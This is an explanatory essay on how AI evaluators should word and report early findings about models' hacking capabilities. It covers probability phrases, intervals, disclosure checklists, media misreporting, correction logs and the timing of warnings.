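Publishing a scale only partly solves the problem. In a 24-country study published by David Budescu and colleagues in 2014, members of the public read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the intended probabilities. Their answers were usually too close to 50%, so they took "very likely" to be less likely than the IPCC meant, and "very unlikely" to be more likely. Their estimates were more accurate when the sentence itself included the numerical range. A tester who writes "highly likely (80–90%)" will therefore probably communicate better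 than one who links to a table of definitions.

Two phrases that express the same probability can also lead people to different decisions. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants advised someone with migraines on whether to try a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when doctors thought there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when the doctors thought this was "quite uncertain". Yet people judged both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30%.

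A developer has the same choice when wording a finding. "It is possible that the model can break into hardened systems" draws attention to the danger, while "it is not certain that the model can break into hardened systems" draws it to the doubt. Both can be true of the same test results. Adding a probability range makes the choice matter less, because readers can see how likely the developer thinks it is that the model has the capability.

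Some organisations may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants, published in 2020. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, some with a numerical range and others with a verbal warning that the true number could be higher or lower. The ranges reduced trust in the figures and their source only slightly, while the verbal warnings reduced it more. One of the experiments took place on the BBC News website, so the finding isn't limited to artificial surveys.

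This is fairly good evidence for publishing intervals, but it may not fully apply to hacking tests. The ranges in those experiments were far narrower than the 7% to 65% interval for 3 successes in 10. The figures were also mostly official statistics, and readers may react differently to a company describing its own product.

### What a usable statement contains

In its post on time horizons, AISI gives what it calls the full interpretation of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimates that the model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that it gets 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's set-up and that the tasks are similar to those in AISI's narrow suite. Without that explanation, many people would take the result to mean that the model can work for 16 minutes.

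Almost every part of that sentence prevents a misunderstanding. "We estimate" marks the figure as an inference, and the last condition keeps readers from applying it to attacks on whole networks. The sentence gives neither an interval nor the likely direction of error, but AISI supplies both elsewhere in the post, noting that the token limit "understates what frontier models can do". AISI also lists questions the evidence doesn't answer, including how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. It promises to update its estimates but doesn't say when.

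A complete early statement needs a few more items:

| What to state | What readers may otherwise assume |
|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | An early checkpoint's score applies to the released model |
| The testers' access, including how long they had | A failure to find anything followed a thorough search |
| Safeguards on or off | Any customer could get the same result |
| Tools and token budget | Scores from different set-ups are comparable |
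| Number of attempts, and whether the testers fixed it in advance | One striking run is typical |
| Result with its interval | A rate from ten attempts is exact |
| Likely direction of error | The model can't do better than its score |
| What the result doesn't show | A simulation stands for any company's network |
| Date of the next update | The first figure is still current months later |

It also helps to limit sweeping claims. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser", which still can't be fully confirmed from public records (see "Did the first reports on Claude Mythos Preview hold up?"). The claim would have been easier to evaluate if Anthropic had said how many products it meant and how many of them outsiders had checked.

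Comparisons between models need the same care. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. It correctly described the gap as within the margin of error, but added that GPT-5.5 "may be the strongest model tested so far". The gap probably amounted to only three successful attempts. A better summary would be that the two models scored about the same.

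### One result at three lengths

Suppose a tester has just recorded 3 full solves in 10 attempts on a simulated network. The model, here called X, is hypothetical, and the network resembles AISI's The Last Ones. It is easiest to write the technical statement first and then shorten it:

> We ran the 2 May checkpoint of Model X ten times on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. We fixed the number of attempts in advance and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Each attempt began with access to one machine inside the network, a standard set of hacking tools and a budget of 100 million tokens. Nobody helped the model. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 attempts (30%; exact 95% interval 7% to 65%, for this network and set-up only). In several others it was still making progress when its tokens ran out, so a larger budget would probably raise the rate. The network had no active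 defenders, so the rate on a closely monitored network would probably be lower. We had the model for five days and have not tested the version the developer plans to release. We will publish 20 more attempts by 30 June and list any changes at the top of this page.

The two-sentence summary keeps the points that would most change a reader's mind:

> In early tests with its safeguards off, Model X completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It had no human help, but it had access to the network from the start. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show whether Model X could break into a well-defended company. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of its success rate in this test.

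The headline has room for only the most important limits:

> AI model completes simulated attack on undefended company network in 3 of 10 tests

These three versions agree because each shorter one only leaves things out. Someone who reads the headline and then the technical statement will find added detail and no contradiction. "AI can hack company networks" would overstate the finding, because the network was simulated and undefended. "AI fails most hacking tests" fairly describes seven failures in ten, but it understates the risk, because an attacker may be able to try again.

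The technical statement gives two directions of error because the 30% result can be used to answer two questions. It is probably too low as a measure of what X could do on this network with more tokens, and probably too high as a forecast of how X would do against a company that monitors its network. A tester who wrote only that the result "may be an underestimate" would be right about the first question and probably wrong about the second.

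News coverage may omit a caveat even when it appears at the top of a report, as happened with Zero Energy. In the introduction to its post, the AI Security Institute (AISI) stated that the cyber safeguards were off and that the results therefore don't reflect performance in public use. Constantin's headline omitted this, though the article's short description includes it. Benchmark.pl went much further with its Polish headline, *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), which claims that ChatGPT broke British security in five hours after experts had spent months building it. "ChatGPT" suggests the public product and "British security" suggests a real target, but AISI had tested a model without its cyber safeguards on an invented company.

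Thesis9 worded the finding briefly and accurately. It asked in its headline whether GPT-6.2 Astra can hack a network on its own, and began the article with "Yes, in a test setting." It then mentioned, still in the first paragraph, the missing safeguards, the lack of a security team and the head start the model got by mistake.

### Reporting standards and what papers leave out

A reporting standard can prompt testers to include details they might otherwise forget or prefer to omit. STREAM, which researchers proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, covers how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities. Its first version dealt with chemical and biological tests and came with a three-page template. Much of the standard would apply equally to hacking, but a cyber report also needs to state the attacker's starting access, which protections were on, whether anyone was defending the system,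 and whether the flaws were already public.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 academic papers that tested language models, in fields including medicine, law, coding and education. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they examined gave the date of the tests. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract.

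Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. They give the example of a study in which a small, older model, with no reasoning mode or tools, does badly at diagnosis. The abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails". Each step is understandable, but the reader ends up believing something that the study didn't test.

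The models in these papers were often well behind the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But it was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated their test dates and used a model with a score on the index. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates for many of the other papers, which may have exaggerated the gap, or researchers who report dates may tend to use newer models. Either way, missing dates make it harder to know how outdated a result is.

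Small shortcomings in a test can also compound. If each of nine features of the set-up, such as the tools or the reasoning mode, let a model show 95% of its ability, the model would show 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its ability overall. At 90% each, it would show 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that this treats the features as independent, while in practice one can make up for another. The calculation therefore supports reporting the whole set-up, but it can't be used to correct a score.

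VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist, was proposed because existing clinical standards don't fit the most common kind of study, a simple test of a named model on a practical task. Such a checklist would be useful for hacking tests too, though it can only establish what the researchers reported, not whether better tools would have changed the result.

Developers' reports have similar gaps. Ziosi and colleagues say that adoption of model cards and system cards is uneven, and that most organisations don't systematically list ways people could misuse their systems. They left communication and reporting out of their review of open problems to keep it manageable.

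### Correcting a published claim

The change log for a preliminary finding should be a dated list that gives each old claim, the new one and the reason for the change. CAISI updated its Kimi K3 assessment in August without this information, so readers had to compare news stories to work out what might have changed.

The reason matters because a new figure doesn't always mean the old one was wrong. AISI handled this well with Mythos Preview by stating that its second set of results came from a newer checkpoint, so the first set could still accurately describe the older one. But if a tester discovers that a target lacked its normal protections, the original claim was wrong, and the log should record that plainly.

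The log also has to be where people will see it. Someone who finds an April post through a search engine may never read the correction in a May post, so the tester should add a note to the top of the April post. The note won't reach people who saw only a headline, which is another reason to make the headline accurate from the start.

Forecasters can also keep a log of how their judgements change. The NCSC published assessments of AI and cyber threats in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the first two say they use the same probability yardstick. With a table of changes to each judgement, readers could see, for instance, whether the agency still considers fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely".

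### Speaking early or waiting

An early warning is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

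Defenders therefore had roughly three months between the warning and the rise. The warning can't account for all the patching, because AI tools were also finding more flaws to patch. It also concerned AI in general, not one model. But the sequence shows the risk of calling a warning a false alarm too soon, since the June statement looked overdone in September but fairly good by late November.

A warning is easier to judge if it gives a deadline such as "by 2028" rather than "within months", which never clearly expires. In November, the NCSC's chief executive spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. It will be hard to decide later whether he was right, because "real prospect" isn't on the yardstick and "coming months" has no end date.

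Early publication also makes a developer more accountable, because outsiders can compare a dated claim and its score with later evidence. If the developer waits until it is certain, outsiders see only the final finding and can't tell how long the developer knew about the danger or what it did in the meantime.

However, early warnings can turn out to be false alarms or serve as advertising. Requiring complete statements would help with both problems. A vague warning is easy to issue, but one with scores, a named tester and a promised update can embarrass the company if it turns out to be exaggerated.

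Early statements may also help attackers, so testers usually withhold the names of products with unpatched flaws. The agent software is a harder case, because readers need to know how much it contributed to a result, but publishing its code could give attackers the same advantage. This concern is realistic, because in November the NCSC reported that attackers were combining cheap open models with frameworks originally designed for security testing. Without releasing the software, a tester can say whether it was standard or specially built and how much it raised the score.

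Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if it could change what someone does. A more precise estimate a month later won't much help a company that should patch its internet-facing systems whether the chance of a dangerous capability is 20% or 70%. A government deciding whether to block a model's release may badly need that estimate, since a mistake in either direction would do serious harm. The tester could brief the government privately, start telling affected software makers about the flaws, and publish a short, dated warning for everyone else while the tests continue.
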